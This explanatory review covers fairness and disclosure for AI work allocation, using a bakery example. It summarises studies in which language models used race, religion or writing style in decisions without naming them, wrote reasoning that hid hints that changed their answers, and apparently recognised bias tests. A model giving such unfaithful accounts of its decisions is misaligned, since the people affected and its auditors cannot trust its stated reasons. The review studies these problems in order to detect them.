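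Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried this with a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones and ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." Their median rating of trust in the algorithm was 3 out of 5 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. The app also recommended a salad, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did.

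With ten people per group and no statistical tests, this was only weak evidence, and later results are mixed. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that explanations that made little sense to people led them to underestimate an image classifier's accuracy. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's predictions about Eurovision songs, and participants tended to follow their own intuition.

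*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) provides the best evidence that people can be satisfied without learning anything. In the study, 189 people practised choosing the best age at which to claim an American state pension, with real explanations, empty ones or none, and were then tested without help. Those given empty explanations were off by 3.05 years on average, compared with 2.87 for those given none and 2.52 for those given real ones. Yet people given empty explanations were about as satisfied with the AI agent as those given real ones. The test for this equivalence only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and being satisfied with an AI agent isn't the same as thinking it fair.

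Shymanski and colleagues summarise a follow-up closer to fairness, in which Lee, Kim and colleagues studied the removal of online comments. They found that empty explanations made human moderators seem less biased, but not AI moderators. If that carries over to the bakery, Ben might calm down when his manager tells him "we assign batches according to our allocation process", but not when he reads it on a screen.

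### Reasons from a language model

A language model can use criteria other than the disclosed ones without anyone intending to mislead. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several models to screen résumés that were identical except for names signalling race or gender. All the prompts told the models not to discriminate. With short prompts, there was almost no difference between groups. When the prompts included realistic details, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black and female candidates.

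The researchers then looked at the models' stated reasons. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor. Some of those 63 may have been close calls, but chance doesn't explain interview rates that were 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates.

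In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such unmentioned factors and tested seven models on decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In one loan case, adding a sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in one version and acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

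Some of the factors were not demographic. Gemma 3 27B approved formally written loan applications 4.4 points more often than informal ones but usually did not give this as a reason. Models also differed in how often they mentioned a factor. GPT-4.1 mentioned one concept related to race in 6% of ordinary responses and Grok 4.1 Fast in 67.5%, although Grok sometimes mentioned such things only to call them irrelevant.

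In another kind of test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a user's suggested answer. When the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran this test in 2025. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

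Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so low rates aren't inevitable. But in a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the models' written reasoning and only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A more mundane explanation is that answers are shorter and leave most things out. Either way, someone like Ben would normally see only the answer.

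Planted hints are also rather artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. Models trained to think at length reasoned unfaithfully less often, but still did so sometimes.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) describes the experiment closest to Ben's situation, which involves handing out cookies rather than answering exam questions. Four small models, each with and without extended thinking, made hundreds of choices between two options that each had four graded attributes. Two drugs, for example, might differ in efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. Freedman and Toni used each model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. They then compared the attribute that, by these weights, should have mattered most in a new choice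 with the one the model named.

The attribute a model named matched the one with the most influence 61% of the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so they weren't naming attributes at random. Many mismatches occurred when the top two attributes had nearly equal influence. The mismatch rate was 42% in those cases and 11% when one attribute was clearly ahead.

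The estimated weights could be wrong too, so Freedman and Toni checked them by removing information. In 314 cases, the model named a different attribute from the one its past choices suggested. Removing the attribute suggested by past choices changed the decision 59.2% of the time, while removing the named one changed it 36.0% of the time. The named attribute therefore often mattered, but less than the other. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes training models to use particular weights in choices such as which of two flats to buy, and argues more optimistically that models can describe the weights that drive their decisions.

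### Changing one factor at a time

The bakery can run the same kind of test without understanding how its system works. It picks a factor it hasn't disclosed, changes only that factor, and sees whether the allocation changes.

Suppose the manager suspects that the language model is influenced by how politely people write. The manager takes 200 past rounds and makes two copies of each, one in which Ben's messages are polite and one in which they are curt but say the same thing. Speeds, rota and everything else stay the same. The result might look like this:

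- In 176 rounds, Ben gets the same batch in both copies.
- In 18 rounds, he gets the letters only when he is polite.
- In 6 rounds, he gets the letters only when he is curt.

Effect of politeness = (18 − 6) / 200 = 6 percentage points

Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so some changes would occur even if politeness made no difference. But these changes should go in both directions about equally often, and a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur only about 2% of the time. After such a split, the manager should either stop telling people that the system considers only speed or stop pasting in the messages.

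The disclosed factors are also worth testing. In the bail experiment, the most trusted explanation listed jail terms and missed court dates, which the model did not use. If changing Ben's speed never changes his batch, then the disclosure "considers your speed" is false.

### What the check can miss

The check works poorly on proxies. If the manager changes Ben's age in the second system's records, the output doesn't change, because age isn't an input. The system passes even though every decorator over 50 gets squares. Changing the training course would show that the course matters, but not that it stands in for age. The manager has to compare the batches that older and younger decorators receive to see that.

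Language models can rely on proxies for race that nobody designed. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. Models favoured candidates from historically Black colleges over those from mostly white colleges in the same cities. College membership might signal things besides race, but the gap shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using separate data. In their tests with names, the same edit kept gaps below 2.5 points. This edit brings the claim that a model ignores race closer to the truth, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a small business renting a commercial model won't have.

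The check also covers only the factors someone thinks of. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to suggest factors, which helps, but the model can miss some too. When they deliberately gave a model secret biases, their method caught 85% of those biases.

It is hard to change exactly one thing. Arcuschin and colleagues threw out 42% of their candidate factors because the edits might have changed something else. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical qualifications, and five models estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. But the versions also differed in wording. For example, they described men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". In a smaller test that separated the wording from the names, titles and pronouns, the latter accounted for between a third and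 three fifths of the gap where they had a detectable effect, and the wording accounted for the rest.

Finding no bias may also reflect the test's design more than the system's behavior. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five recent models about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Newer models may be less biased, but the prompts were minimal, and Karvonen and Marks had also found almost no bias with minimal prompts before they added realistic detail.

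The models also seemed to detect obvious tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked them to rank four applications that were identical except for the names, the models tied all four every time. Asked afterwards what such comparisons were for, they usually described a fairness or bias test. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect the identical content. In rankings of applications that really differed, being listed first gained a candidate 0.11 places, at least as much as any effect of race the researchers measured. The bakery should therefore swap the order of Ana's and Ben's names between runs, or it may mistake an effect of the order for an effect of something about Ben.

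Vohra and Ravikiran warn that passing a test in one input format doesn't show that a system would pass in others. If the manager tests the language model with a table of speeds and later pastes in staff messages, the earlier result no longer supports the claim that the model considers only speed.

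## Design choices for an AI teammate that assigns work

Suppose the manager has changed one factor at a time and confirmed that the program assigns work by speed. The bakery can change the rule so that Ben gets fewer squares, or keep the rule and explain it better. It should decide on the rule before working on the explanation, because if everyone at the bakery thinks tedious work should be shared, even a clear message about speed would only explain a rule that nobody wants.

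That advice is an inference. Chang and colleagues changed both the algorithm and the instructions between their two experiments, so the bakery study can't show which remedy works better.

### Adding difficulty to the score

The program currently chooses whichever allocation produces the most cookies. That allocation gives Ana all the letters and produces 13 cookies per round, or 104 over eight rounds. Each round in which Ben gets the letters instead reduces the total by two cookies.

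Simply deducting points for tedious work wouldn't help Ben. Every round has one square batch, so the deduction would be the same whoever did it. The program has to consider how unevenly the square batches fall:

Score = cookies − weight × gap in square batches

The gap is the difference between Ben's number of square batches and Ana's. The table shows the scores for two weights, and for a version that squares the gap and multiplies the result by 0.125. The highest score in each column is in bold.

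| Ana's letter batches | Ben's letter batches | Cookies | Gap | Score, weight 0.5 | Score, weight 1.5 | Score, squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 104 | 8 | **100** | 92 | 96 |
| 7 | 1 | 102 | 6 | 99 | 93 | 97.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 4 | 98 | 94 | **98** |
| 5 | 3 | 98 | 2 | 97 | 95 | 97.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 96 | 0 | 96 | **96** | 96 |

With a weight of 0.5, Ana still gets all the letters, and with a weight of 1.5, she and Ben split them evenly. No weight makes a split in between score higher than both, because every swap reduces output by two cookies and narrows the gap by two. A manager who raised the weight gradually would see no change and then a sudden jump to equal shares. Squaring the gap avoids this, because it penalises a large gap much more than a small one. Ben then gets two letter batches, and the team makes about 4% fewer cookies.

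The formula treats all square batches as equally tedious. The bakery could count clicks instead, using a formula from *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams*, which measures how far each team member is from an equal share of the effort:

Distance from equal share = |team's total effort / number of members − own effort|

If a letter batch takes 50 clicks and a square batch takes 200, the team makes 2,000 clicks in a shift, so an equal share is 1,000. Under the speed rule, Ben makes 1,600, which is 600 more than an equal share.

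### Choosing the weight

The right weight depends on how many cookies a more even shift is worth. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work in human-AI task* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar trade-off by asking 800 Americans to act as managers and assign projects to either a human worker or an AI. For each project, participants saw the difference in the two workers' expected accuracy and a rating, from −100 to 100, of how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work.

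In the first experiment, with 200 of these people, it took 3.46 points of enjoyment to make up for the human being one point less accurate. The rate was 3.01 for projects the worker would enjoy less than their usual work and 4.05 for projects they would enjoy more, so participants cared more about sparing people unpleasant work than about giving them pleasant work. This slightly favors balancing tedium, as the formula above does, over balancing liked themes, as Chang and colleagues' Fair-Efficient Algorithm does.

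The other 600 participants also saw how much was at stake in each project. The rate rose from 2.96 at low stakes to 4.03 at medium stakes and 6.11 at high stakes.

The bakery can't take its weight from these figures, because the alternative worker was an AI that nobody had to worry about burdening, whereas a square batch that Ben avoids goes to Ana. Collins and colleagues also didn't ask whether the assignments were fair, or what the workers thought of them. But the bakery could borrow the method. It could show Ana, Ben and the manager pairs of shifts, such as 104 cookies with Ben doing all the squares or 100 cookies with Ana doing two of them, and look for a weight that fits their choices. If they disagree, somebody will have to choose the weight.

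If the weight changes with the stakes, the disclosure has to include that. For example, if the program shares out the squares on an ordinary day but assigns them by speed alone for a wedding order, Ben needs to know both rules.

This matters even more if a language model assigns the batches. Collins and colleagues gave the same projects to 21 models. Enjoyment affected most models' choices, but 13 traded it against accuracy at a significantly different rate from people, and the stakes affected nearly all the models more than they affected people. The typical difference between the high-stakes and low-stakes rates was 18.1 points for the models and 3.2 for people. At high stakes, five models chose the more accurate worker in every case where accuracy and enjoyment conflicted. If a manager casually calls an order important, the model might therefore ignore tedium entirely.

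### Guaranteeing a minimum share

The bakery could promise each person a minimum number of letter batches instead of choosing a weight. Claure, Chen and colleagues designed an algorithm that guarantees this kind of minimum while it is still learning who is better at the job (*Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, 2019).

A multi-armed bandit is a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing several slot machines. Here the options are people. A standard solution gives each person an index and chooses whoever has the highest:

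Index = average score so far + 2 × √(ln T / n)

T is the total number of turns and n is how many this person has had. The second part is a bonus for people the algorithm has little data on, and it shrinks as they get more turns.

Claure and colleagues added fixed turns to guarantee each player a minimum share. With two players and a 25% minimum, the algorithm divides the game into blocks of four turns. Each player gets one turn per block, and the index determines who gets the other two. With a 33% minimum, each block has three turns, and the index determines who gets the remaining one. With a 50% minimum, the players alternate.

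The researchers prove that the score lost while the algorithm learns who is better grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of turns. But they compare the algorithm with the best schedule that keeps the same minimum, so this loss doesn't include any score lost by guaranteeing that minimum. In the bakery, guaranteeing Ben 25% of the letters would reduce the total from 104 cookies to 100, and guaranteeing him 50% would reduce it to 96.

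### How weak and strong players reacted

The researchers tested the three minimums on 282 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants played a version of Tetris in pairs, and in each of 30 turns the algorithm gave one player control of the next seven pieces. Afterwards, participants rated the system on 7-point scales. The researchers called the player who did better in each pair strong and the other weak.

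Weak players trusted the system more with a 33% minimum than with a 25% minimum (p = 0.037). The difference between the 50% and 25% minimums was not quite significant (p = 0.061). The evidence for any effect on trust is weaker than it appears, because the paper reports p = 0.025 for the overall test, but the reported F value corresponds to about 0.045.

Ratings of fairness did not differ significantly between the three minimums. With the 25% minimum, weak players rated the system's fairness to themselves at 3.97 and strong players at 4.82, a significant difference that did not appear with the other two. However, the gap between weak and strong players did not vary significantly with the minimum, so weak players may be a little less satisfied whatever the minimum.

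These effects may be small partly because the minimums changed the allocation of turns less than they seem to. Suppose Ana has had 12 turns with an average score of 0.5 and Ben has had 6 with an average of 0.3. Adding the algorithm's bonus for uncertainty gives Ana an index of 0.5 + 1.06 = 1.56 and Ben an index of 0.3 + 1.51 = 1.81, so the algorithm picks Ben even without a minimum. In a game of only 30 turns, this bonus matters more than skill. The researchers had noticed in pilot tests that a 25% minimum and no minimum produced similar allocations, so they left out the version without one. The bakery's speed rule, which never gives Ben any letters, is much harsher than anything they tested.

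Team scores did not differ significantly either, and the median was highest when players alternated. Weak players scored less per turn on average with the 25% minimum, and Claure and colleagues suggest that they make less effort when they get few turns. That may be right, but the researchers decided who was weak after the game, and the lower of two averages will tend to look worse when it is based on fewer turns, because it varies more by chance.

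Several players worked out the rule without being told. One of them still objected to it, writing that the more competent player seemed to get more turns, "Which makes sense but was why it felt unfair."

### Relations between teammates

Unequal allocation may also affect how Ana and Ben get on. In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction*, Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues (2018) had 62 pairs of people each build a tower from 20 wooden blocks. A robot arm handed each block to one partner, and only that person could place it. In some pairs, each person got 10 blocks, while in others one person got 13 and the other 7.

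Pairs with equal shares rated their satisfaction with the relationship at 6.16 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.65 for pairs with unequal shares. This is a fairly large effect (0.73 standard deviations). Tower height did not differ significantly between the two groups.

The bonuses may partly explain the relationship ratings, which people gave after being paid. Partners with equal shares of the blocks received $4 each, while in the other pairs one person got $6 and the other $2. The researchers also averaged the two partners' ratings, so the result doesn't show whether the person with fewer blocks was unhappy or the one with more was embarrassed.

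The experimenters told every pair that the robot would give each block to whoever could best help the team at that moment, so each block publicly signaled who was better. A program that considers only speed likewise marks Ben as the weaker worker every round, and disclosing the rule makes this explicit. The tower study can't show how much this signal mattered, because everyone heard the same explanation. Still, its possible effect is a reason to describe the rule in terms of the team's output ("this gives us the most cookies") rather than Ben's shortcomings.

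### Leaving difficulty out

If the bakery decides it can't spare even four cookies, it should keep the speed rule and say plainly that the program ignores how tedious the batches are.

This is unlikely to please Ben. People may like to hear that an algorithm ignores race and gender, as in the experiment by Morse and colleagues, but Ben wants the program to consider difficulty. He would at least know that the program isn't trying and failing to share the square batches, and he could take his objection to the manager, who chose the rule. The bakery could also pay extra for square batches, which would restore the balance in Adams's ratio without reassigning any work. Both suggestions are inferences from theory and related findings.

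### What to tell the team

Suppose the bakery chooses the squared gap instead, so Ben gets two letter batches per shift. The manager might write:

> The program assigns work to make as many cookies as possible while sharing out the square batches. It uses only your decorating speeds and how many square batches each of you gets. It does not use your age, how long you have worked here or what you write in staff messages. At your current speeds, Ana gets six letter batches per shift and Ben gets two. If you think your speed or the rule is wrong, please tell me.

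The first three sentences give the rule. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, tested this kind of information with 71 people in 23 groups, who divided goods using Spliddit, a website that applies mathematical rules for fair division. Explaining the rules did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Most of the larger experiments on general descriptions had similar results, so the bakery should give the rule to be accurate and not expect better ratings from it.

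The list of ignored factors is meant to correct wrong guesses about what the program considers. Many people in the tower study guessed wrong. One thought the robot had noticed how gently they placed the blocks, and another thought it was responding to what they said, but the researchers had fixed the order in advance. The manager could ask decorators what they think the program considers, then include the wrong answers in the list. No experiment has shown that this works better than using the word "only", but it adds just one sentence.

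The fourth sentence gives the resulting distribution, and the evidence for disclosing this is mixed. On the platform in *Transparency Fallacy*, showing the time and reward for each task raised ratings of distributive fairness. In the study by Lee and colleagues, a table of what people had asked for and what they got made the division seem fairer to some and less fair to others. Both reactions are to be expected if the table is informative. Under the old rule, a notice that listed "Ana eight, Ben none" would only have confirmed Ben's complaint.

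The figures should cover a whole shift or longer. A single round always looks unequal, because somebody always has the squares.

The message also includes the program's purpose. Explanations usually cover only how the system reached a result, but *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) argues that people who want to contest a decision also need to know why the organisation built the system that way. The paper proposes this without testing it in an experiment, but it makes sense for Ben because he can't dispute the bakery's reasons until he has heard them.

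### Allocations people can read

People also learn from what the system does. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* studied "legible" allocations, in which people can tell who is meant to do what by watching the robots move. Suppose a person's job is to pick up one of two balls, and both seem equally likely at first. If the robots' movements are four times as likely when the person's job is the left ball as when it is the right, then by Bayes' theorem the probability of the left ball rises to 4 / (4 + 1) = 80%. The robots look for the allocation and movements that maximize this probability, even if another combination would finish sooner.

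In an online test, 50 onlookers guessed the roles in legible teams more accurately than those in teams that aimed only for speed. In one of the two games, they chose to join the legible team in 111 of 150 comparisons. The 11 people who worked with real robot arms also preferred the legible teams and identified their own job in them more accurately, though not faster. The researchers deliberately chose efficient teams whose roles were hard to guess, so the advantage would often be smaller in practice.

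Ben can already see that he has squares, but that doesn't tell him why he got them. The idea could still help him see the pattern. His two letter batches could come in any of the eight rounds. If they always come in rounds four and eight, he can soon predict them, whereas random timing might look like luck or favouritism. This is an inference, but trying it would do no harm because the timing doesn't change the number of cookies.

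### When to tell people and how to check

The evidence on timing is indirect. Reasons given with a result helped more than general descriptions given beforehand, so the simplest plan is to explain the rule before the first shift and give a short reason with each batch, at least until people are used to it.

A video from the tower study shows another reason to speak early. One participant held out her hand for the next block, but the robot gave it to her partner. She pulled her hand back, he looked uncomfortable, and they exchanged awkward smiles. If the program announces who gets which batch before delivering anything, Ben won't reach for the letters.

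The manager should then check whether the message got through. Since confidence is a poor guide to understanding, as Saha and colleagues found, it would be better to ask Ben what would happen in a new case than to ask whether he understands:

- You get twice as fast at letters. Could your batches change? (Yes.)
- You find the squares more exhausting than Ana does. Could your batches change? (No.)
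- You complain about the program in a staff message. Could your batches change? (No.)

The second question is the most useful, because the program counts square batches but doesn't measure how anyone feels about them. If Ben answers yes, he has probably taken "sharing out the square batches" as a promise to consider his fatigue. These questions are a suggestion and would need testing too.

### Letting people change the result

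The evidence for giving people some control over the division of work is stronger than the evidence for any particular wording. Lee and colleagues let each group discuss and adjust the division after seeing the explanations, and this made the result seem fairer throughout the study. The groups could adapt the division to circumstances the algorithm had no information about, and they discovered while trying to improve it that no division would please everyone. Because the adjustments came after the explanations, the study doesn't show how well control would work without explanations.

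Tausch and colleagues describe what such control could look like in a factory. A worker whose hands are tired passes a task to a robot, and takes one back if the robot does it badly. This is harder in the bakery because relieving Ben gives Ana extra work. If every swap needs her consent, he may never get one. One solution is to keep the speed rule but give Ben two swaps per shift that Ana can't refuse. The bakery loses four cookies, the same as if it guaranteed him two letter batches, but he can choose when to take them. We can only guess whether Ben or Ana would find this fairer.

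An appeal is a weaker form of control, because someone else decides. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a case in which a bank's algorithm refused a loan to a fictional applicant. They varied whether the applicant got an explanation, whether a bank employee checked cases the algorithm was unsure about, and whether the applicant could appeal.

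The right to appeal clearly raised ratings of procedural fairness, and the explanation raised ratings of informational fairness. The employee's checks made no detectable difference to procedural fairness, and the data were about seven times as likely if the checks had no effect as if they had one. A civil servant did make the process seem fairer in the holiday rental experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, but that civil servant decided every case. An appeal that let Kim object and send more information to the same system worked about as well as one in which a new person decided from scratch.

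Some of this gain is true by definition, because one of the seven questions about procedural fairness was whether decisions could be corrected, and the right to appeal raised ratings on that question by far the most. It also raised ratings of whether Kim had a voice, but only from −1.84 to −0.81 with the first kind of appeal and −0.65 with the second, on a scale from −3 to 3, so participants still didn't think Kim had much of a say.

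The grounds for an appeal may matter more than who hears it. In a preliminary study by Yurrita and colleagues, 28 of 58 people said they would contest the factors behind a loan refusal or the weight of each factor, and 10 said they would contest the use of AI. If the bakery only offered to retest Ben's speed, it would not address the objection he has been making all along. The manager therefore ends the message by inviting complaints about the rule as well as the measurements.

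### Gaming the rule

People who know a rule can exploit it. Suppose Ben learns that the original program considers only speed. He normally finishes three squares, so the program predicts 10 + 3 = 13 cookies per round if Ana does the letters and 8 + 3 = 11 if Ben does. If he finishes no squares in the speed test, the first prediction drops to 10, and the program gives him the letters in all eight rounds. The team then makes 88 cookies per shift instead of 104.

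The same trick works less well if the program also squares the gap, because Ben would go from two letter batches to five, a gain of three rather than eight. Sharing out the tedious work reduces both the gain from cheating and the motive to cheat.

The bakery can also make faking harder by taking speeds from ordinary shifts instead of a single test. Ben would then have to pretend to be slow every time he gets squares, and the manager may remember that he finished three last week. Batches and clicks are hard to fake too, but if the program asked people how tedious they found the squares, both Ana and Ben would have a good reason to say "extremely".

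Keeping the rule secret doesn't stop people from trying to influence the outcome. Lee and colleagues cite earlier work on organisations which suggests that people who don't know the standards may act on false assumptions, with undesirable or unfair results. A decorator who mistakenly thinks the program rewards politeness will write nicer messages. If the decorator knows that it rewards speed on letters, they may practise letters instead, which is what the bakery wants.

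None of the experiments described here measured how often people game a disclosed rule, so the size of the risk is unknown. It seems modest for a small team whose members can see each other's work. It would be greater on a platform with thousands of strangers, where it might make sense to disclose the factors and their importance but not the exact thresholds.

### The EU's rules for platforms

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 will give some companies less choice about disclosure. It covers platforms that organise people's work through apps or websites, such as delivery and ride-hailing services. It would not cover a bakery that simply employs Ana and Ben.

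Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers that they use automated decision-making systems and what kinds of decisions these systems make or support. Platforms must also disclose the main parameters the systems consider and their relative importance. Workers must get this information in writing by their first working day. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the directive also gives workers access to human review of significant decisions and lets them contest decisions that affect their working conditions.

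Article 9 requires more than the bakery's original notice, which gave no weights and no way to object. But the article does not require a list of what a system ignores, so a courier could receive everything required and still not know whether the app accounts for hills.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The day before, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so and that about half of the other 24 countries were debating bills. It also reported that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. On 3 December, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) counted one more country. The fourth is probably Lithuania, which is listed with the other three in the keywords of *Csak négy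 ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report on the same count.

The European Commission has urged member states to act quickly, and those that are late risk fines. A directive generally has to become national law before a worker can rely on it against a private company, so a courier in most EU countries can't yet use this one to make a platform disclose how its app assigns deliveries.
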